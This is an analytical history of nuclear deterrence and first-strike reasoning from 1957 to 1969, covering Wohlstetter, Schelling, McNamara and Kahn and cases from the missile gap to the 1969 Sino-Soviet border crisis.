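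Failing at any one hurdle means failing altogether. If, to use invented figures, a bomber has an independent 80 percent chance of clearing each of the last five, it has only about one chance in three of destroying its target. The list can also be used to judge a technological lag. More accurate enemy missiles make the second hurdle harder, radio jamming makes the third harder, and better air defences make the fifth harder. An enemy's lead in launching scientific satellites does not in itself make any hurdle harder, though the rocket that launches the satellite may.

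Public confidence often rested on bad information about these hurdles. Many people believed that a third of SAC's bombers were always in the air and ready to fight. Flying hours reported to Congress in 1956 implied that an average of about 4 percent were in the air, including aircraft without bombs.

Wohlstetter described deterrence as "a matter of comparative risks", in which Soviet leaders would weigh the danger of attacking against the danger of doing nothing. He did not claim that they wanted war. But their country had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered, and they might come to believe that they would lose far fewer by launching a surprise attack. If they also feared a disastrous defeat in a smaller war, a revolt spreading from Eastern Europe or an attack by the United States, striking first could look like the smaller risk.

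The Soviet missile force grew more slowly than many Americans feared, so the danger around 1960 was less immediate than Wohlstetter suggested. But his reasoning about vulnerability did not depend on a rapid Soviet buildup, and it also applied to American missiles. The United States was preparing to put Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe as a visible answer to Soviet rockets. These intermediate-range missiles took time to fuel and apparently had no blast-resistant shelters. The Soviet Union could deliver perhaps 50 to 100 times as much explosive power against bases that close as it could at intercontinental range. The missiles would therefore be poor at retaliating but quite useful in a surprise attack. Wohlstetter warned that Soviet leaders might read them as a sign that the United States meant to strike first, so an attempt to catch up could make an attack more likely.

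### Whether fear of attack feeds on itself

If each side's forces are vulnerable, each has reason to fear that the other will strike first out of fear. Schelling illustrated this with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. A small initial suspicion could grow in this way until one of them fires.

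In Schelling's first full model of two rational players, each chooses between attacking and holding back. Peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and being attacked by surprise −0.5, so both prefer peace even to a successful surprise attack. He then gave each player a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality, misjudgement or accident, and assumed that both players knew these chances.

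The model produces either peace with some risk of accidental attack or certain war, and the layers of fear never gradually turn a small fear into a large one. If each side has a 20 percent chance of attacking by mistake, holding back is still the best policy for both, and the danger stays at its original level. If each has an 80 percent chance, both attack deliberately. With these payoffs, the switch comes at 50 percent. Only one side needs to be above that level, because the other will attack in self-defence and the first, expecting this, will attack too.

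In Schelling's model, both players can see whether the basic danger is big enough to justify an attack. If it is not, neither has to worry that the other will attack out of fear. This assumes that the players know each other's payoffs and chances of error, and that each trusts the other to choose peace when peace is best for both. Governments rarely meet these conditions. Schelling used them to isolate the effect of compounded fear, not to describe Washington and Moscow.

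He did get the "multiplier" effect when he changed the model. One version simply assumes that people become more likely to shoot as they become more nervous, which does not involve a rational decision. In a more interesting version, each government relies on an imperfect warning system that can miss a real bomber or mistake a seagull for one. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will accept weaker evidence that one has begun. This makes it less likely to be surprised but more likely to attack in response to a false alarm. The other government sees the increased danger and accepts weaker evidence too, which makes the first more afraid again.

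This process can settle at a higher level of risk or run out of control, depending on the numbers. Sometimes the risk does not rise at all. For example, if the enemy has also become harder to surprise, a mistaken attack would do the attacker more harm, so a government may become more cautious. Both sides would usually be safer if they agreed to demand better evidence before attacking, but neither can easily observe what evidence the other will accept in an emergency.

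Schelling showed that fear can feed on itself between rational governments, and set out conditions under which it would. He did not show that this must happen or how strong the effect would be between two real countries, and he used no measurements from real warning systems. His results do not support the common claim that any mutual suspicion between nuclear powers tends to spiral into war.

Schelling concluded from this analysis that the weapons on both sides should be protected. If two gunfighters each know that the other will live long enough to shoot back with unimpaired aim, neither gains by drawing first. By this reasoning, a missile that can hit only cities is defensive in effect, because its owner has no reason to fire it first, while the owner of a missile accurate enough to destroy other missiles is tempted to do so. The US Navy had to look for ways to detect submarines, in case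 the Soviet Union found one, but Schelling thought Americans should hope that none existed. He thought an invulnerable Soviet force might even make the United States safer, by removing a Soviet reason to strike early.

Larger arsenals could also make a lag less important. Suppose each side needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate adequately, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground. If the defender has 200 missiles, the attacker needs just over 200 to prevent that retaliation. If the defender has 800, the attacker needs more than 2,400, three times the defender's force. At the higher level, a side that falls somewhat behind has little reason to panic. Schelling called the example too specialised to be a strong argument for arms races, but it shows why a lag that is dangerous when arsenals are small can be unimportant when they are large.

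### The strike threshold, worked through

This simplified example, with invented numbers, applies these ideas to a state that is behind. Suppose the state loses S if the enemy strikes first, and F if it strikes first and the enemy retaliates with whatever forces survive. Let p be its leaders' estimate of the chance that the enemy will attack if they wait, and assume the state loses nothing if peace holds.

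Waiting then has an expected loss of p × S, and striking has a loss of F. Striking looks better only if p × S is greater than F, so p must exceed the strike threshold, F/S. This condition is a special case of one that Schelling gave in a footnote, which weighs the loss from attacking by mistake against the loss from failing to attack when one should have.

If S is 100 and the enemy's retaliatory force is well protected, F might be 95. The threshold is then 0.95, so leaders who are 90 percent sure that an attack is coming should still wait. If a first strike would destroy most of the enemy's forces, F might fall to 40. The threshold is then 0.40, so leaders who think an attack is 50 percent likely should strike.

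In this calculation, a technological lag matters only if it changes F, S or p. If a rival has faster aircraft or better computers but neither affects the outcome of a nuclear exchange or the chance of one, the threshold does not change. If the rival is ahead in hiding its missiles, F rises for the state that is behind, which gives it less reason to strike.

Strategists worry about a lead that lets the rival find and destroy the other side's missiles. Such a lead lowers the rival's F from 95 to 40, so the rival becomes readier to strike. The lagging state still faces the rival's intact arsenal, and its own F is still 95. It has more reason to fear an attack, so its estimate of p might rise from 1 percent to 20 percent, but this is far below its threshold. Even if the rival's new weapons also raised its S to 120, the threshold would fall only to 0.79. A lag of this kind therefore makes the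 leading state more dangerous before it does the lagging state. Both states have a low threshold only when both forces are vulnerable, as in Wohlstetter's comparison with an old-fashioned gun duel.

Assuming that peace brings no loss leaves out the preventive motive, since a state that expects to fall further behind may fear peace as well. If it expects a loss of C even without an attack, because the rival will later dictate terms to it, the threshold becomes (F − C)/(S − C). With C at 20 and S at 100, the threshold falls from 0.40 to 0.25 against a vulnerable enemy, but barely falls, to about 0.94, against a protected one. If C is larger than F, striking looks better even when the state expects no attack, but against a protected enemy, leaders would have to consider peace on the rival's terms nearly as bad as a nuclear war.

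The calculation is greatly simplified. A government cannot really rate the destruction of a country on a scale of 100, and its estimate of p in a crisis might be little more than a guess. Some leaders would also refuse to start a nuclear war however high p was.

### McNamara's standard

Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary in 1961, made survivable retaliation a standard for deciding how many weapons to buy. He called it "assured destruction". *Recommended FY67 71 SRF* (1966), a memorandum on strategic forces, defines it as a clear ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker "even if that attacker were to strike first".

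McNamara's Defense Department had to quantify unacceptable damage, and it later lowered its figures. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on nuclear policy, McNamara at first wanted to be able to kill 25 to 30 percent of the Soviet population by immediate effects and destroy two-thirds of Soviet industry. A declassified paper in the National Security Archive puts the loss of about a quarter of the population at 55 million people. According to the paper, nobody could say precisely how much destruction was needed, but it was reasonable to assume that this much would finish the Soviet Union as a national society. The later standard was 20 to 25 percent of the population and half of industry.

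The State Department's *Editorial Note* on these requirements draws on a book by Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, two of McNamara's analysts. They called the lower figures a "judgment" that the secretary had reached and the president and Congress had accepted. The analysts had also calculated that 100 one-megaton warheads reaching the Soviet Union would kill about 37 million people, or 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. Two hundred would kill 21 percent and destroy 72 percent. The second hundred added only 6 percentage points to the deaths and 13 to the industrial damage, and further warheads would add even less per dollar.

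The point of sharply falling returns was a sensible place to stop buying weapons, but it was not evidence of what Soviet leaders feared. The prospect of losing Moscow alone might have deterred them, or in a desperate crisis nothing might have. The standard also only loosely determined the size of the American force. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, wrote that McNamara chose 1,000 Minuteman missiles because Congress would find the number acceptably large, and that McNamara could not have shown it to be strategically necessary. The Air Force had wanted between 2,400 and 10,000, and the standard was useful to McNamara partly as an argument against such requests.

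Assured destruction was measured by surviving forces because a Soviet attack would target US nuclear forces first. In *Mutual Deterrence*, a September 1967 speech, McNamara said that the United States must be able to "absorb the total weight of nuclear attack", including attacks on its missiles and command system, and still destroy the attacker's society. Comparing the two arsenals before a war could not show whether this was possible. Schelling had observed that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 percent chance of surviving. In the worked example, assured destruction keeps F high for the Soviet Union, whether or not it has more missiles than the United States.

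In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara also asked his government to consider the Soviet Union's interest in having a protected retaliatory force. If the United States built forces to destroy Soviet missiles, or defences to shoot them down, the Soviet Union could be expected to respond. An American effort to limit the damage from retaliation after a first strike might then leave both sides with larger forces and no lasting reduction in that damage.

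### The case for superiority

Not everyone accepted that enough surviving warheads made relative strength unimportant. McNamara himself had earlier said, in *McNamara’s “No Cities” Speech* (1962), that the American aim in a nuclear war should be to destroy the enemy's military forces, not his civilian population. He soon played down this idea but did not completely give up damage limitation. Official statements collected in the Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* still required forces that could limit the harm to the United States by reducing the enemy's ability to wage war.

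Herman Kahn, who had studied weapons and strategy at RAND for eleven years, made the best-known argument for taking damage limitation seriously. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he described a range of "tragic but distinguishable" outcomes for the United States, from 2 million to 160 million dead, and argued that a government had a duty to care which one occurred. Wohlstetter agreed at least that limiting damage could matter, writing that deterrence might fail through an accident and that defences could then mean 120 million survivors instead of 50 million.

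Kahn also argued that the United States needed more than a protected force to defend its allies. Such a force might be enough to deter an attack on the United States itself, but the United States had also promised to defend Western Europe, if necessary by using nuclear weapons first. Soviet leaders might not believe this promise if keeping it meant the certain destruction of American cities. Kahn therefore wanted what he called a credible first-strike capability, supported by shelters and evacuation plans, so that an American president could threaten to attack and the country could survive Soviet retaliation, though he did not recommend an unprovoked attack.

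Supporters of the Air Force argued for a large lead over the Soviet Union. In a 1959 preface to Wohlstetter's essay *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Air & Space Forces Magazine's editors criticised the growing belief that the United States could safely fall behind as long as its weapons could still destroy Soviet cities. They accepted that the force left after an attack was what counted, but concluded that deterrent strength must be "overwhelming — not marginal". The disagreement was partly about how to guard against uncertainty. If nobody knows how well the enemy's missiles will work, a large margin protects against surprises, but as RAND had found, a larger force gives little protection if all of it is parked where one attack can destroy it.

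Kahn's case is harder to answer, because McNamara's standard barely covers threats on behalf of allies. The weakness in Kahn's case is that anything that helps the United States survive retaliation also makes it more willing to strike first, and Soviet leaders would have to allow for that when they estimated the chance of an American attack. They could not know that Washington wanted the capability only to protect Europe.

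It was also doubtful that the United States could limit the damage much. McNamara's analysts estimated that very many Americans and Soviets would die whether the United States had no missile defence, defended 25 cities or defended about 52. These estimates are strong evidence that the United States could not have escaped lightly from a war with the Soviet Union in the late 1960s, but they do not show that saving some millions of people was worthless.

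If McNamara was right, a state can tolerate a considerable lag as long as enough of its weapons would survive an attack. But if Kahn was right that superiority makes threats more believable, a state that fell behind could lose disputes it would once have won, even though it could still retaliate. It would then have reason to fear falling behind even in peacetime, but its rival's surviving missiles would deter it from attacking just as strongly.

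## 1957–1969: what nuclear powers did when they thought they were behind, or about to be caught

While strategists debated how much a lag mattered, governments had to respond to real and imagined ones. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking them in missiles. By autumn 1961 the US government had discovered that it was far ahead, and Soviet leaders could no longer hide their inferiority. American officials then studied a disarming strike on the Soviet Union, and later attacks on China's unfinished nuclear programme. In 1969 Soviet officials hinted that they might attack China's nuclear sites.

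### The United States and the missile gap, 1957–1961

The rocket that launched Sputnik in October 1957 could also carry a warhead to the United States. A month later the Gaither committee, an expert panel Eisenhower had asked to study civil defence, warned him that Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) might be able to destroy nearly all of Strategic Air Command's bombers on the ground by 1959. In the National Security Agency's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, one of its analysts recalled that newspapers went further, crediting the Soviet Union with hundreds of operational ICBM launchers and the United States with none. John Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

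American analysts had recently made a similar mistake about bombers. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, Soviet pilots in 1955 apparently flew the same ten new aircraft around a reviewing stand in different formations. Observers thought there were at least 20, which by the usual rules meant up to 40 in service, and the analysts came to believe the Soviet Union was ahead.

U.S. intelligence agencies disagreed widely about Soviet missiles. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists each service's 1960 forecast. In September 1961 the agencies issued a new joint estimate, which the U.S. State Department has published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*.

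| Estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | Expected by mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

The joint estimate in June 1961 had been 50 to 100 missiles, according to John Gresham of the Warfare History Network, so the analysts cut it by at least three-quarters in three months. The new figure was probably still too high. The American Prospect's *U.S. Military Plan Nuclear First Strike 1963* (1994) puts the number in place at four, all at Plesetsk in northern Russia. The analysts concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs while they developed a better one. Carl Kaysen, an economist on Kennedy's White House staff, said in a 1986 interview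 for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that the missile gap turned out to have "the other sign", meaning that the United States was ahead.

Anyone who believed the Gaither committee's warning had a reason to attack in 1958, before the Soviet missiles arrived. But Eisenhower had already ruled out preventive war, and the committee recommended protecting the bombers, building more missiles and giving the population fallout shelters. The fear did encourage thoughts of preemption. Robert Sprague, one of the committee's directors, later recalled talking to General Curtis LeMay, who had run Strategic Air Command for most of the decade. LeMay said he would destroy the Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack, whatever national policy was.

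The United States mainly made its forces harder to destroy. The Strategic Air Command (SAC) spread its bombers over more airfields and put many on alert. According to Kaysen's memorandum *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), by September 1961 SAC could launch nearly 900 aircraft and missiles, with almost 1,500 weapons, on an hour's warning. The Navy sent its first Polaris missile submarine on patrol in November 1960. The Air Force developed Minuteman, a solid-fuelled missile that it could keep ready in an underground silo.

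This programme outlasted the fear that had justified it. McNamara wanted 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 36 Polaris submarines. Kaysen and Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, thought 500 or 600 missiles and half to two-thirds of the submarines would be enough, partly because the Soviet force had proved so small. Kennedy accepted McNamara's figures, partly because of his own campaign promises and partly because of pressure from the Air Force, according to Kaysen. The mistaken belief that the United States was behind therefore helped to produce a build-up that left the Soviet Union behind.

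The missile gap is imperfect evidence about states that really are behind. The United States had many more bombers than the Soviet Union throughout, and Eisenhower, who had seen photographs from U-2 spy planes, never fully believed in the gap. But the officials and politicians who did believe in it mostly asked for more weapons and better protection for them, rather than an attack.

### The Soviet Union and the missiles in Cuba, 1961–1962

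Soviet leaders knew how few ICBMs they had, but Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, had spent years boasting about his missiles. In June 1961 he set a December deadline for a German peace treaty that would have changed the status of West Berlin, which American, British and French troops protected. He dropped the deadline on 17 October. Four days later Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, gave a speech on American military strength that Kennedy had approved. Gilpatric gave no figure for Soviet missiles but made clear that Washington did not believe the boasts (Burr 2001, *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*). He said that any Soviet move that brought American retaliation would be "an act of self-destruction".

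Khrushchev already knew his forces were weak, but he learned from the speech that the Americans knew it too, so he could no longer rely on a bluff. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Learning from the Missile Crisis*, members of Kennedy's team also began to hint that in an emergency the United States might use nuclear weapons first and leave the Soviet Union unable to hit American targets.

The Soviet Union had some ability to retaliate. According to the September 1961 estimate, its ICBMs posed a grave threat to a number of American cities but only a limited one to American nuclear forces. Kaysen expected Soviet bombers to carry more than three-quarters of the explosive power of a full attack, but an American first strike might destroy many of them at their bases, and Soviet leaders could not be sure how many would survive. The Soviet Union also had 250 to 300 launchers for missiles with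 ranges of 700 and 1,100 nautical miles, which could reach Europe but not the United States.

Khrushchev could have waited for a better Soviet ICBM, which American analysts expected to be ready in late 1962, with the force growing quickly after that. Instead, in the spring of 1962, he decided to secretly send some of his plentiful shorter-range missiles to Cuba, where they could reach the United States. The plan was for about 40 launchers, some for a newer missile with a range of at least 2,000 nautical miles. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the Soviet Union had only 20 or 30 ICBMs, so the deployment would have more than doubled the number of its land-based missiles that could reach the United States. No known evidence shows that Khrushchev considered attacking the United States before the gap widened, and he had too few missiles to disarm it.

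Historians disagree about how much the missile balance influenced Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba. He said that he wanted to protect the island, where the United States had backed a failed invasion at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. In his memoirs, he said that the missiles would also have evened out the balance of power. Repelling a landing did not require missiles that could reach Washington, and Soviet troops with short-range weapons might have deterred another invasion.

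*The Real Cuban Missile Crisis* (Schwarz 2013) puts more weight on American behaviour. The United States was deploying Jupiter missiles near the Soviet Union, and Soviet leaders suspected that Washington found a first strike attractive. In February 1961, Senator Albert Gore Sr. had called the Jupiters a provocation and wondered how Americans would react if the Soviet Union put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Schwarz also writes that the Kennedy administration had "strongly considered" a first strike during the Berlin crisis of 1961. This is an overstatement, because the officials who drew up the first-strike plan did not recommend using it, but Soviet leaders had no way of knowing that. Khrushchev probably had several motives. The threat to Cuba helps explain why he put missiles there, but Soviet inferiority better explains why he sent ones that could hit American cities.

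The Soviet deployment of missiles to Cuba made an American strike much more likely. The missiles stood in the open and took hours to prepare for launch, so they would have been easy to destroy, like the Thor and Jupiter missiles that Wohlstetter had criticised. After a U-2 photographed the sites in October 1962, Kennedy's advisers debated bombing them and invading the island, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade.

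An invasion of Cuba could have led to nuclear war, because the Soviet forces there had battlefield nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Crises, 1961–1963*, a book chapter on Paul Nitze, who was by then a Pentagon official, concludes that the harsher action he favoured would have led Soviet forces to use these weapons against American troops. That is uncertain, but American commanders took the possibility seriously. On 2 November some generals still wanted to invade, because they doubted Khrushchev's promise to withdraw the missiles. General Maxwell Taylor, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Kennedy in a memorandum published by the National Security Archive that the invasion plans were adequate as long as nobody used nuclear weapons. If the defenders did, he expected very heavy initial losses and an overwhelming American nuclear response against military targets.

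Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to remove the Jupiters from Turkey. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, finds that early writers attributed the outcome to Kennedy's skill, while later researchers describe a "dangerous draw" that owed much to late compromise and luck. The Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade closing the gap by building ICBMs at home.

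### An American first strike considered over Berlin, 1961

During the Berlin crisis, American officials had to decide what they would do if Soviet forces closed the routes to the city and then defeated the troops sent to reopen them. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, but only one plan for using them, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP-62). It assigned weapons to 1,077 aim points in the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe, and called for attacking China even if it had stayed out of the war. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) also reports an estimate of 104 million Chinese deaths. Kaysen asked whether a president would really order such an attack because the Soviet army had driven back three divisions.

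Kaysen's alternative, developed with McNamara's aide Harry Rowen, was a small surprise attack on the Soviet forces that could reach the United States. The plan depended on the new intelligence. Kaysen assumed there were at most eight ICBM sites, four of which the United States could then target, and allowed two aim points for each of the eight. He added 46 bomber bases and 26 airfields that the bombers would use on their way to the United States, for 88 aim points in total.

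Strikes on the 26 airfields could wait an hour, which left 62 points for the first wave. Kaysen assumed that 42 of these formed 21 pairs, each close enough together for one bomber to hit both points within 20 minutes. Covering the pairs and the remaining 20 points would take 41 bombers. If a quarter of the aircraft failed on the way, the United States would have to send 55. They would cross the Soviet border at low altitude in scattered places and drop all their bombs within 15 minutes of each other.

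Kaysen estimated that the first raid would kill fewer than a million people in the Soviet Union, and probably not many more than 500,000. The United States would keep most of its weapons in reserve and tell Khrushchev that it would spare his cities if he spared American and allied ones.

The estimates of American losses were much less reassuring. Kaysen thought that anywhere from none to almost all of the Soviet force, which he put at 1,000 to 2,000 megatons, could survive. The Soviet Union might have more missile sites than he assumed, its bombers might have scattered, and its submarines might be at sea. Even a few megatons on American cities could kill between 5 and 13 million people, because New York and Chicago were so densely populated. The official minimum estimate of American deaths under SIOP-62 was 16 million. Western Europe was within reach of Soviet medium-range missiles, which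 Kaysen left for a second wave of aircraft to attack.

The memorandum also described a danger in SAC's response to false alarms. If the bombers took off on a mistaken warning, they might fly for six hours before being recalled, then need about eight more on the ground before they could take off again. The United States would be weaker during that time, and Kaysen feared that officials who knew this might refuse to accept that an alarm had been false.

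Kaysen proposed a disarming strike as the next step if the United States was losing a war on the ground. It would not have been preventive, since fear of future Soviet strength was not the motive, nor would it have been preemptive in the usual sense.

Burr writes that Taylor, then Kennedy's military adviser, gave the president a summary of the proposal on 19 September 1961, and that Kennedy asked whether a limited first strike was feasible. The next day Kennedy met General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, who doubted the latest estimate of only about 20 Soviet launch pads. Power advised him that if general atomic war was inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had located the main Soviet nuclear targets. The record of the meeting contains no reply from Kennedy to this advice, but he asked how long Soviet crews needed to launch their missiles.

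A week later he learned that Soviet crews would need 5 to 10 minutes to launch if they were on alert with fuelled missiles, and up to three hours if they were on routine standby. An attack outside a crisis might therefore have hit the missiles before they could be launched. But the plan was for use after fighting had started over Berlin, when the crews would probably have been on alert.

General Lyman Lemnitzer, Taylor's predecessor as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended SIOP-62 in October and tacitly rejected Kaysen's alternative. He argued that American weapons were too vulnerable for the United States to hold many back and use them in stages. He did not object to striking first, because SIOP-62 already included an option for preemption. By then Khrushchev and Kennedy were exchanging private letters, and Khrushchev soon lifted his deadline.

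In the 1986 interview, Kaysen said the study was a rough calculation. He and Rowen had not been very confident in it and had never thought carrying it out was a good idea. Some colleagues had objected that preparing a plan is the first step towards using it. Kaysen thought this argument had some force, but he also thought that having only a plan for an enormous attack might make one more likely.

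The American Prospect cites a briefing that Kennedy received on 20 July 1961, about a nuclear war in late 1963, as a sign of more determined planning. Surviving notes of that meeting do not make clear which side was supposed to attack first, so Kaysen's memorandum is better evidence of what the administration considered.

### American plans against the Chinese bomb, 1963–1964

China had no nuclear weapons yet, so it could not retaliate with them. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reports one adviser's recollection that Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In January 1963, Kennedy told the National Security Council that the main purpose of negotiating a nuclear test ban with Moscow was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb. He expected China to be the main American adversary from the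 late 1960s, and thought nuclear weapons would let it threaten the American position in Asia.

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, reached a less alarming conclusion in a long study finished in 1963. The United States could strike China but China could not strike back at the United States, which Johnson called a "great asymmetry". He thought that Chinese leaders wanted the bomb to deter attacks on their territory, and that they were very unlikely to use it first unless the mainland was under serious attack. He expected a Chinese bomb to frighten China's neighbours and weaken American influence, but not to change the military balance in Asia.

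The Americans also misunderstood the programme they were thinking of attacking. They assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. They had found the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou, but thought it had room for only 1,800 of the 4,000 compressor stages needed to make weapons-grade material. In fact, Lanzhou was months away from producing enough for a bomb, so a raid on Baotou alone would have missed the most important plant.

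In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed possible forms of pressure on China, ranging from diplomacy and propaganda to blockade, sabotage, an invasion by Chinese Nationalist forces from Taiwan, conventional air attacks on the nuclear plants and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. LeMay, who signed the covering memorandum as acting chairman, called overt military force "unrealistic". He warned that China might retaliate, that the conflict might spread, and that China might not keep to a test ban it had been forced to sign. The Chiefs thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly surrendered, but they doubted that Moscow would cooperate.

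Kennedy's civilian advisers pursued the idea anyway. In May 1963 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, raised the Chinese programme with the Soviet ambassador, who refused to discuss it. A Pentagon official wrote a paper listing possible joint measures, the last of which was for American and Soviet aircraft to bomb Chinese plants together. When Averell Harriman went to Moscow in July to negotiate the test ban, Kennedy instructed him to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He told Harriman that the countries without nuclear weapons shouted loudest, and that China would be more restrained once it had them.

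The planning continued without Soviet help. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether anyone could fly 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou without the planes being shot down. He did not want another plan that, like the Bay of Pigs, was based more on hope than realism. The CIA and Taiwan nevertheless agreed to study the idea. In December the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for a conventional air attack. It required so many sorties that the Chiefs suggested looking at a nuclear attack on the same plants. Civilian officials probably ignored that suggestion.

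By the late summer of 1964, American intelligence had concluded that China was about to test a bomb. President Lyndon Johnson was campaigning for election and wanted to avoid a confrontation, and the Soviet Union still showed no interest in a joint effort. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October. American officials kept discussing force for some months, but the most senior ones now thought it viable only if China first committed major aggression against a neighbour.

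Bundy later dismissed the earlier discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". Burr and Richelson disprove his claim about planning by showing that the Joint Chiefs drew up an attack plan and the CIA studied raids. Intent is harder to establish. Kennedy liked to think aloud about sending an anonymous aircraft to destroy the plants, and historians still disagree about whether the "action" he wanted Harriman to discuss was military. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) gives Robert Johnson's analysis most of the credit for American restraint. The study influenced officials, but Kennedy probably never saw it, and the election and the Soviet refusal also discouraged an attack.

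### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

By 1969 China and the Soviet Union were open enemies, and Moscow no longer regarded a Chinese bomb as harmless. On 2 March Chinese troops attacked Soviet border guards at Zhenbao, an island in the Ussuri River. Soviet forces counterattacked about two weeks later, and fighting spread along the border. Robert Farley, a political scientist, writes in his National Interest article *In 1969, Russia and China Nearly Went to Nuclear War* that people on both sides now agree China's leaders planned the first clash. Many historians think those leaders wanted to discourage Soviet pressure after the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

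Soviet forces had an overwhelming technological advantage, but China had the largest army in the world, much of it within reach of the border. China had tested a thermonuclear bomb in 1967 but still had few nuclear weapons. It had little ability to deliver them to Moscow, though it might have hit cities in the Soviet Far East. A Soviet disarming strike was therefore more likely to succeed in 1969 than it would have been later.

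The Soviet government could keep fighting on the border, attack Chinese nuclear sites or try to frighten China into negotiating. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear installations. The director of the CIA told journalists that Soviet officials had also approached foreign communist parties.

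The Soviet Union was now asking what the United States would tolerate, six years after Washington had asked Moscow for help against the Chinese programme. Neither government got encouragement from the other. President Richard Nixon told his advisers in August that letting China be "smashed" in a war with the Soviet Union would be against American interests. On 5 September a senior State Department official said publicly that the United States would be deeply concerned if the quarrel became a major war. Some Chinese accounts describe a much stronger American warning. Farley's *1969 Sino-Soviet War* discusses a claim by the writer Liu Chenshan that Washington threatened a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union if it launched one on China. The claim is contested, and no declassified American document is known to support it.

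Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin met Chinese premier Zhou Enlai at Beijing airport on 11 September, but Chinese leaders still feared an attack. In October they left the capital, dispersed troops and put their forces on alert. Border talks that opened on 20 October did not settle the dispute, but the fighting ended.

Writers disagree about whether the Soviet Union would have attacked China. The Hoover Institution says Moscow was "seriously considering a nuclear strike". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023) treats the Soviet threats as an attempt to force China to negotiate. CCP Watch (2019) similarly argues that, after months of border fighting and diplomacy had failed to bring Chinese leaders to talks, careful hints of a missile attack made them fear for their survival.

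The hints look more like coercion than preparation for an attack, since a government planning a surprise attack would not normally mention it to so many foreigners. But a government that had not made up its mind might do the same to learn how others would react. Without fuller Soviet records of the leadership's discussions, nobody can tell whether Moscow was bluffing or keeping the option of an attack open. The threat could work in either case, because Chinese leaders had to consider that it might be real.

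### Comparing the cases

| Episode | Who considered striking | Could the target retaliate with nuclear weapons? | What the side that was behind did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Some American officers, if a Soviet attack seemed imminent | Yes, mainly with bombers | The United States, which only thought it was behind, protected its bombers and built missiles |
| Cuba, 1962 | The United States, against the missile sites | Yes, but far less heavily than the United States | The Soviet Union moved missiles closer, withdrew them and built ICBMs at home |
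| Berlin, 1961 | The United States, after a defeat on the ground | Probably, on an uncertain scale | The Soviet Union dropped its deadline |
| Chinese programme, 1963–64 | The United States | No | China kept building and tested a bomb |
| Border war, 1969 | Apparently the Soviet Union | Barely | China dispersed its forces and agreed to talks |

Except in the missile gap, the known plans and threats came from the side that was ahead. The simplest explanation is that only the leading side had much chance of disarming its opponent. The Soviet Union could not have destroyed most American nuclear weapons in 1962, and China could not have destroyed most Soviet ones in 1969. But the pattern is partly due to uneven records, because the American government has released many more documents about its nuclear planning than the Soviet or Chinese governments have. A Soviet study like Kaysen's could exist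 without historians knowing about it.

Being behind did not always make a government cautious. China attacked the stronger Soviet Union in March 1969. But it used infantry on a disputed island and apparently expected the fighting to stay limited. Chinese leaders became alarmed when Soviet officials began to hint at nuclear war.

Even a small or doubtful ability to retaliate also gave the weaker side some protection. In 1961 the Soviet Union fell far short of the standard McNamara later set for assured destruction, yet Kaysen could not promise that an American strike would keep Soviet retaliation from killing millions of Americans. The United States had reasons other than retaliation for not attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964. American planners doubted that they could destroy it easily, feared a wider war without Soviet cooperation, and increasingly suspected that a Chinese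 bomb would matter less than Kennedy thought.

The lagging states also had time to catch up. The Soviet Union expected a better missile within a year or so, and China could keep building weapons as long as nobody attacked it. Some ways of catching up were much safer than others. Polaris submarines gave neither side a reason to hurry, but the missiles in Cuba gave the United States a strong reason to attack within days, before Soviet crews could get them all ready to fire.

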